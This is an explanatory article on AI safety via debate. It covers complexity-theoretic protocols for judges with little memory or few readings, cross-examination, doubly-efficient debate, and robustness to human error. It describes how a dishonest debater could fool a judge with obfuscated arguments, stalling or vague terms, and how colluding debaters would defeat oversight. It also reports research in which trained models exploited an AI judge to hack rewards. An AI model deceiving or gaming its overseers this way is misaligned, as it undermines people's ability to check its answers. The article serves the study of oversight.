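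These protocols have two drawbacks as models of human oversight. Their expected running time is exponential, and the refuter must place the first mark before the prover makes the error, so it must know in advance what the prover will write. The theory allows this because it only requires that, for every prover strategy, some refuter defeats it. If all the refuter's messages are hidden, the prover cannot react to them, so its whole recitation is fixed from the start, but a real opponent would still have to predict it.

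The judge's silence is also a severe restriction. Feige and Shamir proved in 1989 that a finite-state judge who can talk to each player in private can decide every problem that any algorithm can decide. Demirci and colleagues show that this remains true even if the refuter sees everything the prover writes. Their judge tosses a coin after every move and announces the result. If it lands heads, the players start over. This stops the prover from stalling, but the judge may have to wait for a run of tails as long as the whole computation. For a computation that takes 100 symbols to write down, the first such run takes about 2^101 tosses on average, a 31-digit number.

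### Saying everything twice

The setup in the last row of the table avoids these huge running times and needs no hidden messages. Without a refuter, a checker that only listens and has logarithmic memory and polynomial time can verify just the problems in NP, according to results that Say and Yakaryılmaz collect. Adding a refuter extends this to the problems in PSPACE.

The protocol is about a game in which the players take turns setting switches to on or off. The game has a list of rules, each of which gives a setting for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them matches. The prover wins if every rule is satisfied. Every problem in PSPACE can be turned into such a game.

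A judge with logarithmic memory cannot remember the settings of hundreds of switches, so the players announce them twice. First they go switch by switch, repeating each setting once for every rule that mentions the switch, so the judge can confirm that the switch has the same setting in all those rules. Then they go rule by rule, so the judge can check whether each rule is satisfied.

A player could still cheat by changing a setting between the two announcements. To detect this, the judge computes a fingerprint of each announcement, as in the streaming protocols, but this one must not depend on the order of the entries. The judge gives each entry a code number, adds a secret number to each code and multiplies the results. If the codes are 5, 9 and 12 and the secret number is 3, the product is 8 × 12 × 15 = 1,440, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 31, whatever the order. If the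 player changes the 9 to a 10, the product is 8 × 13 × 15 = 1,560, and the remainder is 10.

The judge compares fingerprints only for the player whom the second announcement favors, since the other player has gained nothing by cheating. If the favored player's two fingerprints differ, the opponent wins. The judge picks the secret number and the prime divisor at random, which takes a logarithmic number of coin flips.

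### A debate with six heads and one extra rule

Demirci and colleagues' protocol for P, which uses fixed memory and a constant number of coins, has the same weakness as the spot check with one prover. If the judge misses a lie, the debate may go on forever. The remedy is again to reject a share of all claims outright. With six heads, this also leaves the judge barely better than chance, and repetition cannot improve that.

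*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) solves this problem by letting the refuter concede a round. The judge always accepts a true claim if the prover plays correctly. For a false claim, the designer can make the strong error, which includes the chance of an endless debate, as small as desired.

The players debate a game like the one on the spreadsheet. Suppose a machine with k = 3 reading heads can keep track of it. The prover makes the "there is" moves, called existential, and the refuter makes the "for every" moves, called universal. Because the players could otherwise loop forever, Gezer adds three more heads that act as a clock, counting steps like the wheels of an odometer. If the clock runs out, the prover loses.

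The judge has only one head of its own. Each round goes as follows:

1. The judge moves its head to the start of the input and secretly tosses three coins to choose which of the six heads to follow.
2. The prover reports the symbols under all six heads and proposes a move.
3. The refuter replies with a move of its own or concedes the round.
4. The judge compares the symbol reported for its chosen head with the one it sees. If they differ, it rejects the claim and the whole debate is over.
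5. If they match and the refuter has conceded, the prover survives the round and a new one begins.
6. Otherwise the judge carries out the prover's move if the position calls for an existential move, and the refuter's if it calls for a universal one. An illegal move by the prover leads the judge to reject the claim, and an illegal move by the refuter counts as a concession.
7. The players repeat steps 2 to 6 until the game ends. If the prover loses the game, the judge rejects the claim. If the prover wins, the next round begins.

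The judge accepts the claim if the prover survives a fixed number of rounds. If the claim is true, an honest prover wins every game and never has to misreport a symbol. A dishonest refuter cannot hurt the prover by conceding, because a concession only advances the prover to the next round.

### Why conceding a round prevents endless debates

If the claim is false, a good refuter can win every game in which the prover reports the heads truthfully, so the prover has to lie about at least one head. For example, the prover may keep reporting that a clock head has not reached the end of the input when it has. A judge that is following another head doesn't notice. In the older protocol, the clock would then never run out, and the judge would stay in the same round forever.

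The refuter does notice, because it has seen every move and knows where all the heads are. It concedes as soon as the prover makes a false report. Conceding doesn't hurt the refuter's case, because the judge checks the report before considering the concession. If the judge is following the right head, it rejects the claim anyway. If not, the check has already missed the lie, and continuing would only give the prover a chance to stall. In the next round the judge flips new coins to choose a head, and the prover has to lie again without knowing which one the judge chose.

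Under Gezer's general formula, the judge has at least a 1/(4k) chance of catching the lie in any one round, which is 1/12 for k = 3. The prover then survives 53 rounds with probability at most (11/12)^53, or 0.99 percent. At three tosses per round, 53 rounds take 159 tosses, regardless of the input's length.

The formula gives a slightly looser bound than necessary for six heads. Three coins have eight outcomes. Gezer's rule assigns two of them to each of two heads and one to each of the other four, so the judge follows each head with probability at least 1/8. At that rate, 35 rounds (105 tosses) are enough to bring the error below 1 percent.

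The check takes far fewer rounds and coins with the refuter. In the worked example for Gezer and Say's one-prover protocol, eight heads required about 9,430 rounds and some 94,000 private coins, in addition to the public ones. For eight heads, the debate formula gives 72 rounds and 216 coins. The debate also needs none of the algebra in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs.

The debate is certain to end only if the player with the true position follows the protocol. If the prover lies and the refuter does not concede, the round may go on forever. Gezer leaves open whether a judge with the same resources can be guaranteed to halt no matter what the players do.

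Concessions of this kind don't carry over directly to debates with hidden messages. If the refuter's moves are hidden, the prover no longer knows where the heads are and cannot report what they are reading. Only the refuter could report that, and a dishonest refuter would not concede a round because of its own lies.

### How closely a person resembles this judge

Gezer's judge needs little memory. It has to remember the state of the game, which head it is following and how many rounds have passed. If the game has ten states, there are 10 × 6 × 53 = 3,180 combinations, which fit into 12 bits, and the clock adds a few more bits. The judge doesn't have to remember its place in the input, because its head marks the place, as a finger would for a person.

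The length of the debate is a bigger obstacle. A player with a winning strategy never needs more moves than the game has positions, so the clock has to allow at least that many. With ten states, three heads and an input of only 100 symbols, there are 10 × 102³ positions, or about 10.6 million. A person following one move per second without a break could need 123 days for a single round. A program could judge the debate much faster, but then the person would have to trust it.

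The theorems place no limits on the players' abilities. For a problem in P, this is more realistic than it seems, because a computer can work out the best move in each of those 10.6 million positions. But problems in PSPACE and EXPTIME may require far more work than any real system can do.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest prover may then be able to win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw the refuter cannot find in any reasonable time. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 parts, and the refuter knows that one is false but not which. A random guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If the prover splits the disputed part in the same way twice more, the chance that the refuter ends up at a false statement is one in a million. The judge will almost certainly be asked about a true statement and accept the false claim.

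The refuter must also try to win. If it colluded with the prover, it could concede every round of Gezer's debate, and the judge would accept any claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, call the honesty of one debater a strong assumption. Irving and colleagues made their debate a zero-sum game so that each debater would gain by exposing the other's lies, but the incentive only works if training instills it.

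The problem must have a formal definition. Gezer's judge can check a report because the right symbol is on the page, but there is no symbol to compare when the question is whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The spreadsheet game could end with such a question instead of a typed value, but a person would then have to answer it, and the verdict on the whole claim would depend on that one answer. Even on a formal problem, the judge must never misread a symbol under the head it is following, because a single misreading can make it reject a true claim.

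## A debate judge who reads only a few points

Gezer's judge needs hardly any memory, but it has to follow the whole debate, which could take a person months. Another kind of judge can jump to any point in the record but has time to read only a few points. A human supervisor is often closer to this second judge, because human time costs far more than computer storage.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this judge's work by what they call debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict on a given yes-or-no problem, as long as the player with the true position plays well. The judge uses no randomness and can choose what to read next based on what it has already read. The measure counts every reading from the debate or the input, but not the length of the debate or the players'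 work.

### Pointing to one wrong step

Suppose the question is whether a record of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A judge working alone would have to read the whole record. In cross-examination, a prover writes out the whole computation and an opponent points to one wrong step. For this question, the prover writes down after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. The record 1011 contains three ones, but the prover claims the count is even.

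| Place | Record | True count so far | Prover's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Odd | Odd |
| 2 | 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 3 | 1 | Even | Odd |
| 4 | 1 | Odd | Even |

The refuter points to place 3. The judge reads the digit there and the prover's entries for places 2 and 3. The entry for place 2 is "odd" and the digit is 1, so the entry for place 3 should be "even". The prover wrote "odd", so the judge rejects the claim. Pointing to place 4 would have been a mistake because the entry there, though also false, follows correctly from the false entry before it.

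A prover with a false claim can't avoid making a wrong step. If the final entry is false, one entry must be the first false one. Its inputs are all true, so it cannot follow from them. If the prover writes a true final entry instead, that entry contradicts the prover's claim, and the refuter points to the contradiction. An honest prover makes no wrong steps, so the refuter has nothing to point to.

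With only four digits, the judge reads two bits to learn the place and three more to check it, which is more than the whole record. With a million digits, the place takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in all.

The same method works for any computation made up of small steps that each combine two bits into one. The judge reads three bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. For 2^30 steps, a little over a billion, the refuter's pointer to the disputed step takes 30 bits. The judge then reads the result of that step and the two values that went into it, for a total of 33 bits. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes thousands of these steps, but a computation about a thousand times as long would add only ten bits to what the judge reads.

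In the spreadsheet game, the players move from cell to cell and the judge reads every move. The number of readings is one more than the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. If a computation combines about a million values in pairs, then combines the results in pairs and so on, the chain has 20 steps and the judge needs 21 readings. If each of 2^30 steps depends on the one before, the spreadsheet game could take about a billion readings, while cross-examination still takes 33.

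### How few readings could be enough

Changing any digit of the record changes whether the number of ones is even, so the judge must be able to reach every digit in some debate. Its first reading is always at the same place. The result can send it to one of two places for the second reading, one of four for the third, and so on. With 19 readings, it can reach at most 524,287 places. In a record of a million digits, it would never read some of them, and its verdict could not depend on them. It therefore needs at least 20 readings, and cross-examination needs 23. For any problem in which each of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge needs at least log n readings.

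The number of readings that cross-examination needs depends on the length of the computation. For a million-bit input, it needs 43 readings if the computation takes n² steps and 63 if it takes n³. The 2026 paper concludes that such an input requires only around 20 readings, however complex the problem, but that figure is the lower limit.

It would be hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more readings than the minimum. Even a proof that a problem in NP requires log n + 6 readings, or 26 for a million bits, would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. It would imply that every circuit for that problem needs at least 8n steps, because cross-examination of a smaller circuit would take fewer readings. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote, the best proven lower bound for a problem in NP was about 5n.

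### Handing over the judge's own work

A problem in PSPACE may require an exponentially long computation. Pointing to one of 2^n steps takes n bits, so cross-examining the whole computation would save nothing. But Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can decide such a problem by listening to a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a stage after the debate, in which the prover writes out the computation this judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the refuter points to a wrong step in it. In the prime-counting debate, for instance, the prover would also write out the judge's additions and final division. If the original judge needed n³ steps, the new one reads about 3 log n bits. Adding another such stage would gain nothing, because checking the new judge's work takes about as many readings as doing it.

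They also proved the converse, so the problems a judge can decide with a number of readings proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class allows polynomial memory plus a crib sheet of polynomial length, which can depend only on the input's length. With 3 log n readings, the judge could look in at most n³ places. The players can leave out any round the judge would never read, and the crib sheet can be a polynomial-size table of everything the judge might do.

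### Sound bites chosen by coin toss

An older result seems to do even better. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the voter needs only a constant number of bits, chosen with a logarithmic number of coin tosses. The voter always accepts a true claim if the prover plays well, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2, which repetition can reduce. Unlike the judges in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012), who must read in order, this voter can go straight to any point in the debate.

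The first part of the construction reduces the number of messages the judge must read. The players debate a game, and each message repeats the player's earlier moves and answers the opponent's latest challenge. The judge reads the last message from each player. If the two messages agree on a complete game, the judge checks who won. If the game is unfinished, a player has stalled. The judge then picks one of the prover's earlier messages at random, along with the refuter's message just before it, and checks whether either player ignored a challenge or later contradicted itself. In a game of n moves, a stalling prover can pass this check in at most n − 1 of its messages. In a 20-move game debated over 3,803 messages, the judge reads four messages and misses the stalling at most 1 percent of the time.

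These messages can be long. To let the judge read only a constant number of bits, Condon and colleagues use the PCP theorem, a result from the early 1990s about proofs written in a special format. A checker who reads a few random bits of such a proof has a good chance of noticing if it is false. The players encode their messages, and at the end the prover adds proofs showing that the judge would have accepted after reading the messages in full.

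This is consistent with another theorem in the 2026 paper, that coins hardly help, because the two papers count different readings. Condon and colleagues count only the bits their judge reads from the debate. Their judge also reads the entire input, but they don't count those readings, whereas debate query complexity does. If every input bit matters, a judge who tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 readings by that measure, or 17 for a million bits.

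The proof of the 2026 theorem compares two records that differ in one digit and have different answers. One player is right about the first record, and the other is right about the second. If each plays as it would on the record it is right about, the debate is the same for both records. The judge can then tell the records apart only by reading the digit that differs, and it rarely picks that digit at random. With fewer than log n − 3 readings, the judge would give the wrong verdict on at least seven of every 16 such records. The 1995 judge avoids this problem because it has already read the digit. Coin flips greatly expand the set of problems that the 1995 judge can decide. Without them, a judge who reads the whole input and a constant number of debate bits can decide only the problems in P.

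Which count is more useful depends on the task. A count that excludes reading the question omits little when the question fits on a page and the argument about it runs to thousands of pages, but it omits most of the judge's work when the question is about a million lines of code.

A judge that chooses at random where to read also needs an address. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker shortened these debates until they were only slightly longer than the computation of the ordinary judge they replace. For a computation of 2^30 steps, the judge tosses 30 coins plus a smaller number. It has to produce an address of at least 30 bits itself, instead of reading a 30-bit address from the refuter. Drucker notes that using substantially fewer coins would imply a much faster algorithm for some of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

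The 1995 result is also harder to apply to human judgment. The PCP theorem, like Shamir's theorem about a single prover, fails when a computation can consult an arbitrary black box. Cross-examination still works, because the judge needs to check only one step and can ask a person the question in that step.

### One human judgment per debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses cross-examination to reduce the number of human judgments needed. It also requires that the honest debater be able to win with little more work than the original computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues had put no limit on the honest debater's work, so it might have needed exponentially many steps to defend the truth.

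The protocol has three steps:

1. The prover writes out the whole computation. Wherever it calls for human judgment, the prover predicts the answer a person would give.
2. The refuter points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and asks a person if it depends on human judgment.

Suppose the literature review on caffeine and learning covers 400 studies, each of which has to be checked for clear flaws. Checking all of the AI's decisions would take 400 human judgments. In the debate, the refuter picks one study and a person judges only that one, so even 400,000 studies would require just one judgment. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, explains that the debaters' predictions of human answers do not count as human effort.

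If the computation has T steps, each honest player needs on the order of T log T steps. The prover runs the computation once to write it down, and the refuter runs it once to find the error. The theorem also covers problems in which the AI has to find the solution itself. For example, the researcher could ask only whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover would then write a plan, justify it and carry it out, and the refuter could object to any step of this work.

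Without cross-examination, the judge has more to read. The prover states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation, the refuter says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A person still makes only a constant number of judgments, but the judge must read a snapshot of the memory at every halving. With 2^30 steps and a million bits of memory, the judge reads about 30 million bits.

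People answer the disputed questions only during training. When the AI is in use, users accept the prover's answer unless the refuter points out a flaw. Training must therefore teach the refuter to find and report flaws.

The protocol also requires a computation short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. According to the post, an AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that people cannot judge. Spelling out the same reasoning in human terms could take as many steps as there are items in the training set. Having the debaters expand only the disputed part would shorten the work, but it allows flaws that neither debater can find.

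### Questioning copies of a debater

The name cross-examination comes from a rule for debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which debaters argued about physics problems. The dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague. In one debate, a block of ice containing an air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise. If it includes the air, its displacement does not increase. The debater can switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks.

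Barnes and colleagues let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen the later messages. The copy has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which meaning will help its argument later. The opponent can then attack the argument using that meaning, or show the judge that the debater has contradicted itself. Human debaters can only imitate this, for instance by playing in teams of two with one member out of the room. With an AI, one can delete the later messages and ask again.

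Copies also let the players cross-examine a computation that is too long to write out. They can ask a fresh copy of the prover about any entry in the computation's record. The copy isn't told why they are asking, so it has to answer as if the whole record already existed. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions, which may be exponentially long, can be checked in exponential time.

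In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use a similar method without a second debater. The checker saves the prover's state and returns to it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This works if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of the answers it relies on are wrong. In their experiment, an image classifier took the place of human judgment, and the checker consulted it a median of about 76 times, even for a computation that used up to 67 million of its answers. Cross-examination would need only one answer, but it relies on an honest refuter.

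### When people give different answers

The three-step protocol assumes that a question has one human answer. If three in four raters would see a flaw in a study, "yes" and "no" are both possible, and a dishonest prover could always choose the one it prefers. The 2023 paper therefore has a second protocol, in which each such step goes as follows:

1. The prover states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 0.75.
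2. Each player asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The players add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the copies answer 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and the result is 0.47.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the answer for this step is yes, and otherwise it is no. Neither player can control it, because one honest random number is enough to make the result random.
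4. The refuter may object to the stated probability. The judge then asks many people, and rejects the claim if the share who say yes is too far from 0.75.

If the refuter never objects, the judge accepts the final result of the computation.

A prover could still misstate every probability by too little for the judge to notice, and these small errors could add up. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the computation may be to changes in the answers. If no probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result may change by at most K percentage points. K is 1 for a computation that asks one question and reports the answer, and 1,000 for one that accepts a contract only if readers approve all 1,000 of its passages. If every passage is certain to be approved, the contract always passes, but if the probability drops to 99.9 percent for each passage, the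 contract passes only 37 percent of the time.

The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it grows with K² and has a large constant factor. With K = 1, the judge has to notice an error of one part in 600, and the paper's formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. For the contract, K² is a million, so the formula requires about 20 trillion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that gives a tighter bound, reduces the K = 1 figure to about 3.3 million. With 100 raters, chance alone would typically move the share who see a flaw by about four percentage points, so the panel could expose only large misstatements.

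The computation can often be made less sensitive, for example by having 101 readers assess each passage and letting the majority decide. If readers lean clearly one way on every passage, small changes in the probabilities then hardly affect the result. The extra readers take up no human time, because the debaters predict their answers. But even with K reduced to 1, there would be millions of answers to collect after an objection.

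### What the judge still has to do

In the example with 2^30 steps, the judge has to remember a 30-bit address, which is as long as a ten-digit telephone number, and use it to find the two values that the disputed step used. A judge who misreads one digit will probably arrive at a correct step and accept a false claim. A program could look up the address, but the judge would then have to trust the program to show the right place in an unaltered record.

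The judge also has to know which two values the step uses. In the running count, they are always the previous entry and the next digit. In an irregular computation, the judge needs a wiring diagram that lists the inputs to every step. For 2^30 steps with two 30-bit addresses each, the diagram takes up about eight gigabytes. Debate query complexity does not count the diagram's size, because it treats the diagram as part of the judge. A person with little memory would need a computation with a regular pattern, or a trusted program to look up the connections.

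Finally, the judge has to decide correctly whether the step is right. For a logical step, the judge only compares three bits with a rule. A question for human judgment may be much longer. One "reading" of the caffeine literature could mean studying an entire paper, and a person may need definitions from elsewhere in the debate to understand the dispute.

The theorems for human judgment also assume that the person's answer is right by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with a setting in which the person is the checker and may misapply a check. Its guarantees therefore need two error rates for each round: how often the check itself passes a false claim, and how often the person misapplies it.

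## A judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

Random, independent errors in people's answers to the disputed question are easier to deal with than systematic errors, because taking the majority of several judgments removes most of the random ones.

### How fast a majority becomes reliable

Suppose n people judge the same question, and each errs independently with probability e < 1/2. We can bound the chance that at least half of them are wrong by using a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number t > 1 for each wrong judgment.

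1. One judgment multiplies the score by t with probability e and leaves it alone otherwise, so on average it multiplies the score by 1 − e + et. Because the judgments are independent, the average score after n of them is (1 − e + et)^n.
2. If at least half the judgments are wrong, the score is at least t^(n/2). The chance that a positive score reaches some value is at most its average divided by that value. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore at most ((1 − e + et)/√t)^n.
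3. The choice t = (1 − e)/e makes this bound as small as possible, and it becomes (4e(1 − e))^(n/2).
4. Since 4e(1 − e) equals 1 − 4(1/2 − e)², and 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(1/2 − e)²). Here exp(x) means 2.718... to the power x.

The table shows how many judgments this formula requires to bring the error below 1 percent.

| Chance that one person errs | Judgments needed |
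|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15 |
| 30 percent | 59 |
| 40 percent | 231 |
| 45 percent | 923 |

The formula overestimates how many judgments are needed. When e is 10 percent, five are enough. But it correctly shows that the number rises steeply as e approaches 1/2, quadrupling each time the distance to 1/2 is halved. By comparison, reducing the final error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 only doubles the number of judgments.

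If the error rate e is above 1/2, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single person. For example, when 60 percent of people get a question wrong, a majority vote of 231 people is wrong at least 99 percent of the time.

### What slips cost in a long computation

A computation that relies on many human answers needs more repetition, because a single wrong answer may spoil the result. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions and people err one time in ten. To be 99 percent sure that all the answers are right, the designer can limit each majority's chance of error to 1 in 100,000. The formula then requires 37 judgments per question, or 37,000 in all. For a million questions, it requires 59 per question, because the number of judgments per question grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

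*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) shows which computations can avoid even this logarithmic factor. In its model, a program asks one question at a time and can choose each based on the earlier answers. Each answer is correct with probability at least p, a fixed value above 1/2, independently of the others. The table gives the number of questions needed for several tasks on N items, leaving out constant factors. Q is the acceptable chance of a wrong result, and m is the smaller of K and N − K.

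| Task | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Does any of N studies have a flaw? | N | N log(1/Q) |
| Do at least K of them have one? | N | N log(m/Q) |
| Is the number of flawed studies even? | N | N log(N/Q) |
| Which of N drafts is best, comparing two at a time? | N | N log(1/Q) |
| Where does a draft belong in a ranked list of N? | log N | log(N/Q) |
| What is the full ranking of N drafts? | N log N | N log(N/Q) |

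Without errors, the first three tasks take the same number of questions, because the program has to ask about every study. With errors, the third takes more questions than the first by a factor that grows with N. A wrong answer about one study makes an even count look odd, so the program has to be nearly certain about all of them. *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* (Evans and Pippenger, 1996) showed that these extra questions are needed on average over all inputs, not only on the most difficult ones.

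Finding the best draft takes fewer comparisons because a mistake matters only if it occurs in one of the best draft's matches. Feige and colleagues use a knockout tournament in which each pair meets once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and so on. The later rounds have few pairs, so the extra repetitions add little to the total. With 1,024 drafts, the tournament takes 3,049 comparisons, about three times the 1,023 needed without errors. The chance of losing the best draft stays below a constant multiple of the error rate, however many drafts there are, and further repetition can make that chance as small as desired.

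Their lower bounds show that some repetition is unavoidable. Suppose people are right nine times in ten, and a program uses their judgments to decide whether one of 400 studies has a flaw. A flaw in a study would change the probability of each judgment of that study by at most a factor of nine. Suppose the program collects an average of r judgments per study and none of the studies is flawed. Averaged over the 400 studies that could have been flawed instead, the same set of answers would be at least (1/9)^r times as likely. To be right 99 percent of the time in both situations, the program needs (1/9)^r to be at most 1/99. So r must be at least 2.09, which means at least 837 judgments in total.

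The methods in the table work even if people are more reliable on some questions than others, and even if an adversary sets the accuracy of each answer, as long as that accuracy never falls below p.

In cross-examination, people need to judge only the disputed answer more than once. If they err one time in ten, 15 judgments keep the risk of a wrong verdict below 1 percent, however many steps the computation has. Even a million steps would not help a dishonest prover hide a lie, because it cannot predict where people will err.

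### When most of the answers are wrong

A checker may be able to find the truth even when most of the answers are wrong and a majority vote is therefore useless. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) study a polynomial-time checker that consults an honest, all-powerful prover over an unreliable line. An equally powerful adversary can block or alter most of the messages. Some arrive intact, but the checker cannot tell which.

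This is much like consulting a panel of advisers when at least one is honest and the rest may be cheats. The paper's example is a judge with little time who hears two lawyers who both know the case thoroughly. If the checker can tell two advisers apart, the solution is a debate. The paper described this 30 years before Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI safety. The checker asks both advisers which side wins a certain game. If they disagree, it has them play the game against each other, and the adviser who was right wins. With more advisers, the checker pits two who disagree against each other, dismisses the loser and repeats this until the rest agree.

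If the messages arrive without names, a cheat can give the right answer and then discredit it with bad moves. The checker could try to follow every combination of moves, but with three unnamed moves per turn, a 20-move game has about 3.5 billion versions. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz have the checker keep a table of positions instead, with no more rows or columns than there are advisers:

1. The table starts with a single position, the opening of the game.
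2. At each turn, an adviser may pick one column and make a move in every position in it. The results become one row of the next table.
3. If the side to move can win every position in some column, the honest adviser picks that column and plays the winning moves. This creates a row of positions that are all lost for the side that moves next. If there is no such column, the honest adviser passes.
4. In the following turn, every column that anyone picks contains one position from that row. The results of moves from these lost positions line up in a single column of the next table. The honest adviser picks this column, and the pattern repeats.
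5. If all the advisers move in the same turn, the side to move wins. If all of them pass, the other side wins.

This method preserves the honest adviser's good moves, although the checker never learns which ones they were. When the line is unreliable, the checker repeats each question until at least one answer has almost certainly arrived intact. If one message in ten gets through, independently of the others, 73 repetitions per turn give a more than 99 percent chance that every turn of a 20-move game includes a good answer. The table then holds at most 5,329 positions.

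The checker can decide every problem in PSPACE in this way. It cannot decide any others if the adversary sees each honest message before sending its own, even if the checker tosses hidden coins. If the adversary had to go first, the checker could decide any problem, because the honest prover could choose a message that gives the right answer when the checker combines all the messages bit by bit.

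The method tolerates a lot of bad advice, but the checker itself must correctly work out who won the finished game. The method also needs at least one good answer in each turn. Asking again can produce a good answer only if each attempt has some chance of success, which it doesn't if everyone who could answer shares the same false belief.

### Letting the refuter overwrite answers

Suppose that on 80 of 100 questions each person errs 5 percent of the time, and on each of the other 20, 60 percent of people believe something false. One person chosen at random gets 16 percent of the answers wrong on average. A majority vote of 231 people gets nearly all of the 80 right and nearly all of the 20 wrong, so its error rate is about 20 percent. Voting removes the occasional slips but makes an error nearly certain wherever most people share a misconception. With enough voters, the error rate approaches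 the share of questions that most people get wrong.

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving suggested a way for a debate to cope with such errors without anyone knowing where they are. He wanted an assumption about people that was plausible in advance, that experiments could test, and that theorists could build on. The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. A distribution specifies how likely each question is to come up. The debate then has two additional rules:

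- The refuter chooses a set of questions. Whenever the debate calls for a human answer to one of them, the refuter may replace the answer with any other.
- The set may contain at most a share ε of the questions, measured by how often they come up under μ.

If both players have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that survives wrong answers on any set of that size.

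For example, the prover might claim that at least 200 of 400 studies are free of clear flaws. Suppose μ gives each of the 400 questions the same weight and ε is 5 percent, so the refuter may overwrite up to 20 answers. Only 195 studies are actually free of clear flaws, but people would wrongly approve another 15 and count 210. The prover would win under the ordinary rules, but under the new rules an honest refuter overwrites the 15 wrong answers, and the judge counts 195 and rejects the claim. This works for any false claim as long as people are wrong about no more than 20 of the studies.

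Under these rules, some true claims also fail. A dishonest refuter can turn 20 correct approvals into rejections, so the prover wins only if people judge at least 220 studies sound. People may also have rejected up to 20 sound studies by mistake, so the prover is certain to win only if at least 240 studies are sound. The claim that all 400 are sound can never win, because the refuter can defeat it by overwriting a single answer. The rules are useful only for robust computations, whose results don't depend on a few answers.

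The result also changes if the players have limited computing power. The refuter can then choose only sets that it can describe efficiently, and people's actual errors may not form such a set. Irving suspected that a meaningful guarantee was still possible but was not confident.

### Which questions count

The rules are incomplete until someone specifies μ. It could be the distribution of questions people ordinarily receive, or the distribution of questions that reach them at the end of debates, once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving points out that the two may be very different.

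Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in 1,000. Trained debaters might steer nearly every dispute toward a strange kind of question that makes up less than a thousandth of ordinary ones, and people might be wrong about all of those. The low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer no protection. The overwriting rule would not help either, because with ε set at one in 1,000, the refuter could include every strange question in its set, and no true claim that depended on one could win.

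Training can push a model to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, using an AI judge to assign the rewards. When they trained a single model directly on these rewards, the rewards kept rising as the model learned to exploit the judge. Training through debate reduced this exploitation.

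Developers can sample the distribution of questions from debates by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the ordinary distribution. But in both cases, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. In debates, the debaters select the questions, perhaps because people judge them badly. Further training may also change which questions they select, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

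### A frozen copy of the refuter

The refuter cannot simply list its set of questions. If each question is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 possible questions, a 31-digit number. Irving adapts the idea of questioning copies of a debater:

1. The debaters receive the main question. Before they begin, the checker saves a copy of the refuter.
2. To find out whether a question belongs to the set, the checker asks the copy. It resets the copy after each answer.
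3. The checker draws sample questions from μ and confirms that the copy doesn't claim more than a share ε of them.
4. The debate goes ahead, and the refuter may set the answer to any question that the copy claims.

Because the copy dates from before the debate, the refuter cannot first see which answers are inconvenient and then claim those. The prover can also work out in advance what the copy will say. The check in step 3 takes no human time because only the copy has to answer. If ε is 1 percent and the copy claims 3 percent of all questions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 claimed questions instead of 10 or fewer.

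The copy has to know at the start which answers it will want to change anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. A natural remedy would be to build up the set of answers to change gradually, giving each branch of the argument its own share of ε. Irving did not see how to do this, because the same questions may come up in different branches, so the shares would overlap. In prover-estimator debate, the second AI estimates how likely the prover's statements are to be true. UK AISI lists a related open problem for this kind of debate, which is how to let the estimator block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

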